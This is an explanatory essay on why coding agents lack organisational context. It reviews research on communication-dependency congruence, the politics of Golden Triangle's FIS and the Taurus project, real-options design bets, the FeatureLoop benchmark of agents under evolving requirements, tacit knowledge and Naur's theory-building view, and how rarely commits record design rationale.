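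These patterns were not accidents, since the researchers almost never got similar numbers when they shuffled the links in each network at random. But congruence, or how often communication matched the work, was almost no help in predicting a file's bugs or its churn, the number of lines developers changed. In their models, it usually accounted for less than 10% of the combined weight of all the factors, and often less than 5%. Higher congruence also went with fewer bugs in one period and more in the next. A file's length and the number of developers working on it were much better predictors.

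Mauerer and colleagues found no substantial relationship between congruence and quality, whether they defined dependencies by joint changes, by links in the code such as function calls, or by similarity of wording. They also found none when they tested whether congruence in one period predicted quality in the next, or whether quality predicted later congruence.

Mauerer and colleagues argue that the disagreement with Cataldo and Herbsleb is mostly about interpretation. In an earlier study by Cataldo's group of the time taken to finish a request, the coefficient was −0.05 for structural congruence and −0.4 for the request's priority. A manager can change a priority with a mouse click, whereas reorganising teams takes months, so improving congruence may not be worth the effort even if its effect is statistically detectable.

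The point about size is fair, but the two studies also measured different things. Structural congruence depends on formal teams, which volunteers mostly don't have, so Mauerer and colleagues could not test it. They studied only open-source projects, and consider this a minor problem because companies now use similar tools. They seem to dismiss the problem too quickly, since the evidence for mirroring is much weaker in open projects than in firms. They also acknowledge that the modules in all their projects were moderately coupled, and that communication may matter more where coupling is very high.

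The evidence is therefore consistent with congruence having a small benefit inside companies and little or none in open-source projects. It doesn't support the stronger claim that software is usually much worse when communication doesn't match dependencies.

### Reporting lines and failures in Windows Vista

Researchers can also link an organisation's structure to defects in its software without measuring congruence. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) looked at where the people who edited each part of Windows Vista sat in Microsoft's hierarchy, rather than who talked to whom. They covered 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the system, built from more than 50 million lines of code.

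They illustrate their measures with an invented binary that 32 engineers have edited 250 times. People under one low-level manager made 190 of the edits, which is more than three-quarters, so this manager counts as the binary's owner. If no low-level manager's staff had made that share of the edits, the researchers would have moved up the hierarchy until they found a manager whose staff had. An owner high in the hierarchy suggests that responsibility is spread thinly. Another measure is the number of major divisions that made more than a tenth of the edits, which is two in this example.

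The eight measures also include the number of engineers who worked on the binary, the number of those who have since left the company, and the total number of edits. Nagappan and colleagues fitted a model to two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest were prone to failure in the six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the data and compared the organisational model with models built from more traditional measures.

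| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Code churn | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Precision is the share of a model's flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged. The organisational model did best on both.

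Some of this "organisational" information, though, is ordinary change history. The number of edits is one of the eight organisational measures and also one of the three measures in the churn model. A repository also shows roughly how many engineers worked on a file. All eight measures improved the predictions, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of the advantage over churn came from reporting lines and how much from counting people.

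All the data also came from one product, Vista, so the 50 repetitions show that the result is stable within Vista but not whether it would hold elsewhere. Nagappan and colleagues estimated that the method needs an organisation of about 30 engineers and three levels of management, and they planned to repeat the study at other companies.

### Whether poor coordination causes the defects

All of these studies observed projects as they were. Nobody assigned developers to teams at random, so the associations could have other explanations.

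Projects at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telecommunications equipment, spanned several sites and suffered from delays. Herbsleb's *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* reports that the number of people involved strongly predicted the delay, and that work spread over several sites involved more people than comparable work at one site. Distance, the obvious explanation, was not directly associated with delay.

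The same problem could affect the results on failures at the storage and car companies. When many people edit a file, they often come from several teams, which lowers the file's structural congruence. The file may also have more defects simply because many people edit it. Cataldo and Herbsleb controlled for how connected the busiest developer was, but not for the number of developers who had changed the file. That number was one of the two most consistent predictors of bugs in the open-source projects.

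Managers also put people on the same team when they expect their work to overlap, so high structural congruence may partly indicate that the work was predictable. Predictable work is probably less prone to defects whoever does it. And as the IBM builds suggest, problems can prompt people to communicate, which would hide a real benefit of communication.

A reorganisation would allow a better test. If a company moved some developers for reasons unrelated to their code, such as an office closure, researchers could follow those developers' files before and after the move and compare them with files whose developers stayed. If congruence fell and defects then rose, but only in the affected files, that would be much stronger evidence than a correlation across files.

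An agent doesn't always need to settle this. If widely shared files fail more often, it can request a more careful review of any change to them, whatever the reason for the failures. But if it proposes merging two modules because their owners "should be coordinating anyway", or splitting one because its owners aren't coordinating, it relies on a causal claim that these studies leave open.

### What an agent can compute from a repository

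An agent with access to the change history can work out most of the coordination requirements (CR) itself. It can get task assignments (TA) from the names on past commits and task dependencies (TD) from the files that changed together. A short script can combine these during a task to list the people whose work the agent's change is likely to affect. Because the requirements shift every month, the agent should recompute the list each time and give recent changes more weight.

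The list will contain errors. If someone reformats the whole code base in one commit, every file appears to depend on every other. If developers split one task over several commits, the list will miss real dependencies unless something links the commits to the task. Cataldo and Herbsleb studied two companies that had scripts to make this link, and they warn that many projects may not. Coding agents add a new problem, because the name on a commit may belong to a developer who asked an agent for the change and hardly looked at the file.

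CA is much harder to obtain, because an agent rarely sees personnel records or private conversations. Review comments and tickets record some coordination, but the IBM project shows that this record can be very incomplete even when a team tries to keep it complete. An agent that computed congruence from that project's comments alone would have concluded that most of the necessary coordination wasn't happening, when much of it may have been happening elsewhere.

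Suppose four billing developers edit one copy of the retailer's address module and three shipping developers edit the other. If they have always fixed their copies under separate tickets, TD contains no link between the two files and CR contains no need for the groups to talk. If the modules were merged, all seven developers would edit the same file, which would create up to 4 × 3 = 12 new coordination requirements between the departments.

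Leaving the copies separate doesn't quite avoid this. The agent's ticket asks for the same fix in both, so the history will record that the two files changed together once, and all 12 pairs will appear the next time anyone computes CR. The agent can count these pairs before it starts, but it can't learn from the repository whether the seven developers share an office or have never met.

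## Politics and future business plans as reasons for a design

A list of the people whose work a change affects does not show who would object to it or why. Some objections come from politics, meaning conflict over who controls resources, data and decisions. Others come from what people expect the business to need next. Politics and expected business needs can each make one design better than another, and companies often have reasons not to write them down.

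Politics in this sense is the use of power, mostly in making decisions, according to the working definition in *Power and politics in requirements engineering* (Milne and Maiden, 2012). The paper also defines power: Ann has power over Bill if she can get him to do something he otherwise wouldn't, or if she can set the terms on which he acts, for instance by choosing who attends a meeting and what is on its agenda. Requirements engineering is the work of establishing what a system has to do.

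### An accounting system that moved control of data

*Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980) describes the best-known case, which took place at the Golden Triangle Corporation, a chemicals and energy manufacturer with sales of more than $3 billion. (An MIS, or management information system, supplies managers with data.) The company's divisions had considerable independence. Each had its own accountants, who answered to the division's general manager, recorded transactions however they liked and sent summaries to the corporate accountants at headquarters. The divisions could therefore explain unusual figures in their own way before anyone else saw them.

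In January 1975 the company began to introduce a system called FIS. Divisional accountants had to enter every transaction into a single database, under a 24-digit code that showed its type and source. FIS produced the summaries automatically. Headquarters controlled the database and could look at any division's figures at any time.

The corporate accountants were delighted, but the divisional accountants wrote angry memos. One division kept its old ledgers alongside FIS for two years, which doubled the work, until someone took the ledgers away. Whenever the ledgers and FIS differed, the division insisted that its ledgers were right.

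FIS often broke down, and it was awkward for the people who entered the data, all of whom worked in the divisions. The company had fixed most of these faults by March 1978, but the divisional accountants were still resisting about a year later, so the faults probably weren't the only reason. The accountants grudgingly used FIS for balance sheets and taxes but not for working out which products made money. A 1972 memo shows that the planners had wanted FIS to do this, which would have moved an important part of the divisions' work into a system that headquarters controlled.

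The divisional accountants also had no part in the design until 1974, and Markus accepts that this could also explain their resistance. Markus also says that two cases are only suggestive. The 1983 published version, *Power, politics, and MIS implementation*, compares three explanations of resistance: people's own characteristics, poor system design, and the way features of a design interact with the organisation around it. The resistance continued after the repairs, which is evidence mainly against the second explanation.

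The same monthly statements could have been produced if each division had kept its own database and sent totals to headquarters. Tests of the statements would pass with either design, and the choice between them depends on whether headquarters should be able to inspect the divisions. A coding agent asked to tidy up the second design would probably see several databases doing the same job and propose combining them, as it might with the retailer's address modules.

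In Markus's other case, a technical complaint hid a political one. Production controllers at another manufacturer's factory refused to use a new production system, saying that it lacked a report they needed. Headquarters supplied the report in early 1978, but they still refused. Markus concludes that they wanted more staff and more influence with the plant manager, which their counterparts at another factory had. Three of the four began using the system by 1979, once orders had picked up and they could no longer plan production in their heads. A coding agent given a ticket for the missing report could have written it perfectly, and the controllers would still have refused to use the system.

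### How power shapes the requirements

These cases are about how people received a finished system, but power also affects what a system has to do. Every existing system has many faults, and Bergman, King and Lyytinen (2002) argue in *Large-Scale Requirements Analysis Revisited* that a fault becomes a problem to solve only when somebody with enough power to command resources takes it up. There are always more such problems than one project can handle, so people bargain over which ones the new system will address. The paper rejects the idea that requirements for large systems already exist in people's minds for an analyst to collect.

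Bergman and colleagues' main example is Taurus, a system for settling share trades at the London Stock Exchange. The exchange cancelled it in March 1993, after more than six years of development and before any module was in use. The exchange had spent $130 million, and securities companies had invested another $600 million. Bergman and colleagues say that the designers followed established methods and documented their design in detail. But the powerful institutions behind Taurus had never agreed on whom it should serve, and they all acted as though they had because they considered the project too important to lose.

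Conflicts like this can be about what a system will do and whose interests it serves, or about who pays for it. Conflicts over who pays can directly distort the written record, because supporters of a project sometimes understate its cost to get it approved. An agent that reads the approved budget as an honest estimate would then start from a figure that was deliberately set too low.

According to Bergman and colleagues, political trouble also tends to appear as endless change requests, and rarely as open disagreement, because people who lost an argument restate their demands as new requirements. An agent could notice from the tickets that a feature had changed direction five times. Two departments might have been fighting over it, but the team may instead have been learning what customers wanted, and the tickets could look much the same in both cases.

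People who cannot agree on the details of a system can often agree on requirements vague enough to suit everybody. The designers then have to settle the details, because only they work at a level where someone has to choose. Bergman and colleagues think this gives designers too much influence, and warn that people who lose out may later turn against the project. A coding agent in this position decides a political question each time it fills a gap. For example, a ticket for "a shared view of customer data" leaves open which department can correct a record. The agent has to choose, and the departments may take its choice for a decision somebody made.

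### Why political reasons stay out of the record

People often deliberately leave political reasons out of written records. A director who blocked a shared database to protect a department's independence would be unwise to give that reason in a ticket. Milne and Maiden observe that people are reluctant to discuss their political motives and may not be fully aware of them. They add that people commonly find respectable reasons for a decision after making it, and that end-of-project reports may hide conflicts or give one group too much credit.

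A record that hides the real reason for a design is worse for an agent than an empty record. If a design document gives "performance" as the reason for keeping two databases separate, when the real reason is politics or a future business plan, the agent may test the performance, correctly find that one database would be fast enough, and wrongly conclude that the databases no longer need to be separate.

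Writing down the real reason can also do harm by embarrassing a colleague, weakening a negotiating position or restarting the argument. Milne and Maiden worry that even investigating politics could cause trouble by disturbing an organisation's belief that it makes decisions rationally. So a company that wanted to help its agents could not simply order everyone to document their motives.

Human analysts have little formal help with this either. Siadati, Wernick and Veneziano (2017) complain that practitioners have no suitable method for detecting or representing politics, and that the skill is treated as "professional experience". Milne and Maiden pass on some clues from Jeffrey Pfeffer, who studies power in organisations. An analyst can ask people who is influential, see who sits on important committees, look at who benefits from disputed decisions, and notice who has a large office or a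 good parking space. A coding agent can't see offices or parking spaces. It might learn something from who gets their way in disputed pull requests, although that person may just have been right about the technical question.

An agent also can't assume that a decision is free of politics just because it looks technical. Milne and Maiden imagine a project in which people settle data structures rationally, because nobody cares much about them, while several groups fight over the user interface. At Golden Triangle, however, people fought over the data structure.

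### What workplace messages reveal about rank

People may reveal power relations in how they write, even when they don't state them openly. Most research on this uses emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 and whose messages became public during the investigation. In *Power Networks*, Lam, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict from emails between two employees which one outranked the other. It was correct for 80.4% of pairs when given a single email thread, and for 83.0% when given all the messages between the two. Older methods scored 73.0% and 70.0% respectively, and guessing would be right half the time.

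In one error, the network mistook a subordinate for the boss because of the instruction "Don't use the ftp site while I am away", which probably reflected technical knowledge more than rank. In another, it mistook a superior for a subordinate because the superior was very polite. The task was also easier than the one an agent would face, since Lam and colleagues left out pairs of equal rank and the network never had to decide whether either person outranked the other. A language model from 2026 might well do better on the same emails, but it would have the same difficulty with a very polite superior.

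Enron is a doubtful basis for general conclusions. Nobody has officially confirmed its hierarchy, as *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures* (2019) points out, so researchers have had to reconstruct part of the hierarchy they check their results against. Who emails whom is also not a reliable guide to rank at Enron. *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014) ranked employees by several measures of how central they were in the email network. Only two of the main executives made any of the top tens, and on one measure most of the top ten were lawyers.

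*Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) used much better data. It compared Microsoft's actual reporting lines with counts of the emails that 241,718 employees sent each other in May 2019. Email followed the organisation closely. On average, 9.1% of pairs within a team exchanged at least one message that month, compared with 0.2% of pairs from different teams. An earlier study of HP Labs, *Email as Spectroscopy*, also found some resemblance between the email network and the organisation. But a "team" in the Microsoft study was everyone under a manager two steps below the chief executive. These teams averaged more than 2,000 people, far more than the group that would own a module.

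Recovering the reporting lines from the emails was much harder. Josephs and colleagues tried two published methods on the teams of up to 3,000 people. Neither consistently beat a baseline that joins everyone into a tree through the connections with the least email, even though people email their own manager and staff the most. Reversing the baseline to keep the connections with the most email gave the best results. Both trees recovered the top of the hierarchy better than the lower levels, where most of the people who own code are likely to be.

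So an agent with access to a company's messages could often guess who outranks whom, and roughly which large group someone belongs to. But rank is only part of politics. FIS moved power from the divisions to headquarters without changing the reporting lines, so an agent could not have detected the shift even from perfect organisation charts made before and after.

### Design as a bet on what will change

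The people who know about future business needs, by contrast, often have no wish to hide them from the engineers. But the future is uncertain, and a design has to favour some possible futures over others.

Information hiding, Parnas's method of giving each module a decision to hide, is a bet of this kind because it helps only if the hidden decisions are the ones that change. A retailer that expects to sell abroad would hide how it calculates tax. If it opens physical shops instead, the tax module will be well isolated, but code throughout the system will still depend on every order having a delivery address.

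Such bets can be valued using the theory of real options. Baldwin and Clark, economists who applied it to modular design, stress that several options on separate parts are worth more than one option on the whole. Suppose a company tries replacements for two modules, and each replacement is equally likely to be worth ten weeks of work more than the old module or ten weeks less.

- If the modules are independent, the company keeps whichever replacements turn out well. Each is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 weeks on average, so the two together are worth 10.
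- If the modules depend on each other so closely that the company has to take both replacements or neither, it gains 20 weeks when both turn out well, which happens a quarter of the time. In the other cases it gains nothing, because a good one and a bad one cancel out and it would reject two bad ones. The average gain is 5 weeks.

Separating the modules is therefore worth five weeks, before subtracting the work of separating them. If the replacements could only be one week better or worse, the same calculation would give half a week. Greater uncertainty makes the flexible design more valuable, because the company can adopt a replacement that turns out better and reject one that turns out worse. An agent can judge from the code how hard it would be to separate two modules, but how much the replacements might differ depends on the market.

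### A second market, an invented example

A small company sells booking software in one country, and a coding agent gets a ticket to connect the software to the national payment service. The agent can write code for that service alone, or build a general interface that could later support other countries' services. The general interface takes three extra weeks, including human review and testing, but saves ten weeks if the company enters a second market.

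If p is the probability of a second market, the expected gain from the general interface is

10 × p − 3 weeks,

which is positive when p is above 0.3.

| Probability of a second market | Expected gain from the general interface |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 weeks |
| 0.3 | 0 weeks |
| 0.8 | 5 weeks |

The repository shows eight years of sales in one country, so the agent guesses a probability of 0.1 and builds the simple version. This is sensible given the evidence it has. But the sales team is already talking to a foreign partner and puts the probability at 0.8. If the team is right, the agent's choice loses the company five weeks on average.

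The agent doesn't need a precise estimate. If it guessed 0.25 and the right figure was 0.35, it would choose the wrong design, but the expected loss would be only half a week. Large losses happen when the estimate is far on the wrong side of the threshold, which is most likely when the agent doesn't know one important fact, such as the talks with the partner.

The sales team's figure isn't neutral either. People who would run a foreign office may be too hopeful about opening one, and the finance director may know there is no money for it. If the true probability is 0.2, building the general interface loses a week on average. Departments may therefore disagree about the figure, and an agent that asks only one of them will get only one side.

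The choice also depends on when the board will decide. Changing the design would take ten weeks only after a lot of other code had come to rely on the simple version. If the board will decide next month, when the change might still take only four weeks, the agent could build the simple version and wait. The company would then do the extra work of making the design general only if it needed to.

### The case against building ahead

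Many programmers would build the simple version even if they had heard the sales team's estimate. Their slogan is "you aren't gonna need it", which comes from extreme programming, a style of development that became popular around 2000. They argue that people are bad at predicting which features they will need, and that unused flexibility takes effort to build, makes the code harder to understand, and delays the feature that somebody has asked for.

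The calculation above leaves out another of their points, which is that a general interface may turn out to be general in the wrong way. The second country's payment service might require customers to confirm each payment on their phones, which nobody had allowed for. If f is the chance that the interface fits what the second market really needs, the expected gain becomes

10 × p × f − 3 weeks.

With f at 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.75. Even at the sales team's estimate of 0.8, the general interface would save only a fifth of a week on average, and that much extra upkeep would cancel the saving.

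Coding agents make it quicker to change the code later, but they also make the general version quicker to build. If agents halve both figures, the interface takes 1.5 weeks to build and saves 5, and the threshold is still 0.3. Agents make building ahead less attractive only if they speed up restructuring old code more than they speed up writing flexible code in the first place.

The slogan is a good default for someone who knows little about the business, because both p and f are then likely to be low. It is less convincing when the company has signed a contract with the foreign partner and has the payment service's specification, because the second market is then hardly speculative.

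### FeatureLoop: tasks whose requirements arrive in stages

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often, and how precisely, an agent can foresee the next requirement. It uses FeatureLoop, a set of 61 programming tasks from 34 open-source repositories. Each task starts with one request and adds others over two to eight stages, and the agent has to keep everything working throughout. In one task, on the drawing program Excalidraw, the first request is for a menu that creates connected shapes, and a later one is for the connecting lines to find a new route when the user drags a shape.

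The researchers tested twelve models released or updated between July and September 2026, all running inside Claude Code. Each model attempted every task under three conditions, receiving the requirements all at the start, in stages, or in stages with reports of what wasn't working. An attempt succeeded only if every requirement and all the tested original behaviour worked at the end.

| Model | All requirements at the start | In stages | In stages, with failure reports |
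|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Hy4-Preview | 47.5% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.1% | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.1% | 49.2% | 60.7% |
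| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 39.3% | 47.5% | 57.4% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

Every model did worst when it was given all the requirements at the start. This doesn't mean that knowing the plan is harmful, because an agent with all the requirements had only one session to meet them, while an agent working in stages got a new turn for each request and used far more computation. Still, having a complete description of the requirements did not make up for having fewer turns.

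Feng and colleagues also examined all 147 groups of requirements that arrived after the first stage, and judged how much of each group's general direction and, separately, its exact behaviour an agent could have worked out from the earlier requests. They judged the direction foreseeable for 42 groups. The earlier requests also established the main points of the behaviour for only 17 of those 42, and one of the 17 would have been risky to guess. Another 85 groups went in a new direction or depended on information that the user had not yet given.

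The agents' behaviour matched this division. In the staged runs with failure reports, the evaluation software checked whether each later requirement already worked before sending the request for it.

| What the earlier requests showed | Groups | Checks in which it already worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and main behaviour, with little risk in guessing | 16 | 44 of 179 (24.6%) |
| Direction only | 25 | 5 of 291 (1.7%) |
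| New direction, or information not yet available | 85 | 1 of 956 (0.1%) |

The result in the last row is not a failing, because an agent that kept building features nobody had mentioned would be a nuisance. In the first row, however, the agents missed about three-quarters of the requirements that they could have inferred. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 had the most in place early, with 6 of 16 and 6 of 15 respectively. GPT-6 Astra had 5 of 15 and Hy3 had none of 14. These counts are too small to rank the models. Leaving out requirements that mix several kinds of change lowers the overall share in place early to 18.3%.

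The 17 out of 42 also roughly indicates how large f might be. Even when people can see where a product is going, they may know what it will have to do in fewer than half of cases. But the figure is based on judgements, which coding agents made first and one of the researchers then reviewed in full. Feng and colleagues also wrote the later requirements, starting from public requests and extending them to fit the repository, so a company's real plans might be easier or harder to foresee.

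Guessing can also do damage. The researchers rated 40 of the 147 groups as high-risk to build early, because a wrong guess would commit the software to a default, file format or shared behaviour that is hard to reverse. This supports the slogan, but it is also a reason to ask about such decisions before making them.

Once the user told them about the requirements in the last row, the agents implemented 77.3% of them at the first attempt. They were worse at keeping the whole program working. When the software rechecked a requirement that had worked at an earlier stage, it found the requirement broken 11.4% of the time. When a stage failed at first, the agents fixed everything within two corrections only 15.4% of the time.

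FeatureLoop measures the code's behaviour, not its design, so it covers only part of the question. In the first stage, an agent might arrange the code to make the next feature easy to add, without adding it, and the early check would give it no credit. The arrangement might help the agent succeed later, but the scores don't show whether a success came from good preparation or a laborious rewrite. Preparation probably matters in many of these tasks, since 93 of the 147 groups needed changes to several connected parts of the code or to its architecture.

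Feng and colleagues compare FeatureLoop with other recent tests, which also score behaviour. EvoCode-Bench gives agents a fixed series of instructions and keeps testing the earlier ones. LoopsBench reveals all the connected pieces of work at the start, and SWE-Together bases its new requests and corrections on real users' sessions. Researchers could measure foresight in design by giving agents the same first request with different business plans attached and comparing how much work the next request takes under each plan. An agent that used the plans well would choose different structures for different companies.

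### Plans the agent doesn't know and plans nobody has made

In a real company, the 85 groups that depended on new information would include two kinds of situation. Sometimes a plan exists but the agent doesn't know about it, as with the foreign partner talks. A document, or an answer from the right person, would change the agent's estimate from 0.1 to 0.8. In other cases, nobody has a plan yet. No one at the booking company knows whether a competitor will cut its prices next year, so giving the agent access to all of the company's email wouldn't help.

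One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a well-connected human engineer would know. If so, the agent is at a disadvantage that the company could remove. If not, both the engineer and the agent have to guess, and the best they can do is avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. The engineer may still guess better from experience, for example after seeing the company announce three expansions and carry out only one.

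Taurus falls somewhere between the two. Its backers believed they had a plan, and each could have described it confidently, but their descriptions would not have matched. An agent that asked only one of them would have received a clear answer and wrongly concluded that the plan was settled.

A single business decision can involve both kinds of ignorance. Four or five people at the retailer could tell an agent how likely the company is to sell the shipping division. But the time needed to separate a merged address module depends partly on what the buyer wants to do with the code, and the retailer may not have found a buyer yet.

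## What is left out of the written record

Better records can help a coding agent, but how much depends on why the knowledge is missing from the repository. Anyone who knows about the retailer's possible sale could explain it in a sentence, so the company could easily write it down. But an experienced engineer who feels that merging two modules would be a mistake may be unable to say why, even when asked.

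### Recorded, unrecorded and tacit

There are four cases, which the retailer's address modules can illustrate.

| Case | Example | How an agent could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded where the agent can read it | An earlier fix to the postcode check, in the change history | By looking |
| Recorded elsewhere | Board papers on the possible sale | By getting access |
| Unrecorded but easily stated | Billing's engineers know that shipping's director dislikes shared code | By asking, or if somebody writes it down |
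| Tacit | An engineer's sense of where a module boundary should go | By practice or from examples, if at all |

Which of the first two cases applies depends on what the agent can access. Shaw retells a story from Binns, whose component measures wafers in a chip factory. Binns changed some data the component collected for its own use, and other teams complained because their software had come to rely on it. Those teams' code presumably already showed the dependency, so an agent that could search every team's code might have found it, but an agent with only the component's repository could not.

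The third case is easy to overlook because everyone involved thinks the matter is clear. Shaw simplifies an example that Leveson described forty years ago, in which software controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the software had to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged. The system engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the term meant software settings such as a valve's position. A fault occurred just after the software had opened the valve that added catalyst, and the reactor overheated. Either group could have explained its meaning in a few words if anyone had known to ask.

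Shaw instead divides missing context into implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, and tacit context, which is undocumented and often not consciously articulated. Tacit context covers both the third and fourth cases in the table. They are worth separating because asking a colleague works well for the third and badly for the fourth.

### How much of it is really tacit

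The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, we can recognise a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how.

Software engineers often use "tacit knowledge" more loosely. Lyu and colleagues list "inaccessible tacit knowledge" among the challenges of building agents, but one of their main examples is a builder who has to ask a developer why some code is the way it is. If the developer can answer, the knowledge was only unrecorded.

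Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't. They may want to keep it secret, assume that the other person already knows it, or not realise that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is a bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people learn it by taking part in the group's life. Cycling in city traffic takes collective knowledge as well as balance, because the rider has to know what local drivers expect.

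Most of what an agent lacks about an organisation is relational knowledge, which people could write down but don't. A board may keep a sale secret, for example, and nobody tells a new colleague that billing and shipping have different directors, because everybody there already knows. Shaw describes a technical example from 1995, when Garlan and colleagues tried to build a system from reusable components. The developers of several components had assumed that their own component would control the program's main loop. They had documented their work in good faith, but had not realised that this assumption would conflict with other people's components.

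Somatic knowledge is less relevant to software because programmers don't walk around a physical system that they can smell and hear. Shaw saw a clear case of it at a chemical plant that had moved its monitoring into a central control room. Experienced operators used to anticipate problems from a new smell or a change of sound as they walked through the plant, but they couldn't do this from the control room.

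Judgement about design is more likely to be something that programmers cannot fully put into words. One builder whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that exceptional senior developers stand out by their "taste", meaning that they know where to make a change and what a good one would look like. The builder didn't know how to define or measure it. An agent may still be able to acquire some of this taste. Language models learned to write grammatical English from examples, without a full set of rules, and they have been trained on a great deal of good and bad code.

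Collective knowledge is harder for an agent to get from general training, because each company has its own. It includes how strictly people have to follow a rule, and whether a director who says "let's look into that" means no. Employees learn this over months of working together. A colleague can usually explain a single case, but nobody could write down everything needed to interpret the next one.

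### Naur's case against documentation

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, made the strongest claim about the limits of records in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the code and documents are secondary. Programmers who have this theory can do three things:

- explain how each part of the program relates to the affairs in the world that it helps to handle;
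- explain why each part is the way it is;
- see how to fit a new demand into the existing design.

Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several important cases, group B still proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. The documentation already discussed at length the facilities that would have solved these cases. Group A saw the problems immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

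Naur believed that more documentation would not have helped. To modify a program well, a programmer has to notice that a new demand resembles something the program already handles, and Naur thought that no set of rules could define this resemblance. He concluded that re-establishing a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". If the original team has dispersed, he thought, a new team should preferably discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

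The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *You can't design software you don't work on* that good design for a large existing system depends on close knowledge of its concrete details. Goedecke concludes that general design advice from people who don't work on the system is of little use.

Some of what builders say about agents resembles what group B did in Naur's story. One builder told Lyu and colleagues that agents tend to avoid changing the existing structure and keep adding "if" statements to large blocks of code, even when the agents wrote that structure themselves.

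The best reply to Naur is that a new team can build its own theory without receiving the old one. Its members can run the program, change something, see what breaks and revise their explanation. Companies maintain plenty of software whose original developers left long ago. Naur accepted that people could build a theory to fit an existing program, but thought this would be difficult and slow, and that the result would probably differ from the original. His objection is about time and effort, which both fall when an agent can read the whole code base and run thousands of tests in an afternoon. Making one good change also doesn't require the complete original theory. The compiler story is also a single case, in which group A's own solutions were the standard.

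This reply is convincing for the inner workings of a program but weaker for how the program relates to the world. An agent that wrongly believes a function is unused can delete it and see the tests fail, but no test will correct an agent that wrongly believes the retailer's two address modules are separate by accident. Naur's argument is also weaker here, though, because the possible sale is a fact that one sentence could convey to a reader with no special skill.

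Shaw reports that Ford is trying to hire back senior engineers after losing critical knowledge in an attempt to replace people with AI. This fits Naur's view, though the same loss would also have happened if the engineers had known many simple things that nobody had asked them to write down.

Naur assumed that somebody has the theory of a program. Lyu and colleagues found that teams were accepting code from agents before anyone understood it, a problem the researchers call comprehension debt. One builder said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. There may be no developer who can explain why such code is the way it is.

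### What 63 changes left behind

Researchers can count how often people record the reasons for ordinary changes. Design rationale means the reasons for a design choice, including the alternatives the designers rejected and the constraints they worked within. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for design rationale in 63 commits from five open-source Java projects: Spring Boot, Dubbo, OkHttp, JUnit4 and Retrofit.

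For each commit, the researchers collected the message, the comments in the changed code, and any linked issues (public bug reports and requests), pull requests and code reviews. Removing unrelated items left 291, containing 2,602 sentences. Two people independently labelled each sentence with the kinds of rationale it expressed, if any, then settled their disagreements. They found rationale in 253 sentences, about one in ten.

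| Kind of rationale | Commits with it in any artifact | Commits with it in the commit message |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what the change should achieve | 61 (97%) | 60 |
| Need: why the change was necessary | 34 (54%) | 10 |
| Alternatives considered but not used | 9 (14%) | 0 |
| The alternative selected | 4 (6%) | 0 |
| Validation: evidence that the change works | 2 (3%) | 0 |
| Side effects | 2 (3%) | 0 |
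| Maturity of the change | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Constraints on how to make the change | 0 | 0 |

A ninth kind, dependency, didn't appear either.

One OkHttp commit had the message "Dropping ALPN support", which gave no reason for the change. ALPN lets a program and a server agree on which protocol to use. A comment in the code mentioned a concurrency bug in Android 4.4. Two linked issues described the resulting crashes, and one of them discussed possible workarounds. An agent that read only the change history would learn what the developers did, but to learn why, it would have to follow the links and pick out the relevant sentences. In issues that contained any rationale, only about a fifth of the sentences expressed it on average.

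None of the 63 commits had a recorded constraint, but the sample is small. If 5% of such commits had one, a random sample of 63 would contain none about 4% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 5% but need not be zero. Code reviews in other projects do contain design constraints, and researchers have used them to test agents.

The sample also leaves out the changes where design matters most. Sun and colleagues excluded unusually large commits because these often mix several concerns. No commit in the sample changed more than 206 lines or five Java files. A developer fixing a small bug may not have considered any alternatives, in which case nothing is missing from the record. Large redesigns probably attract more discussion of alternatives and limits.

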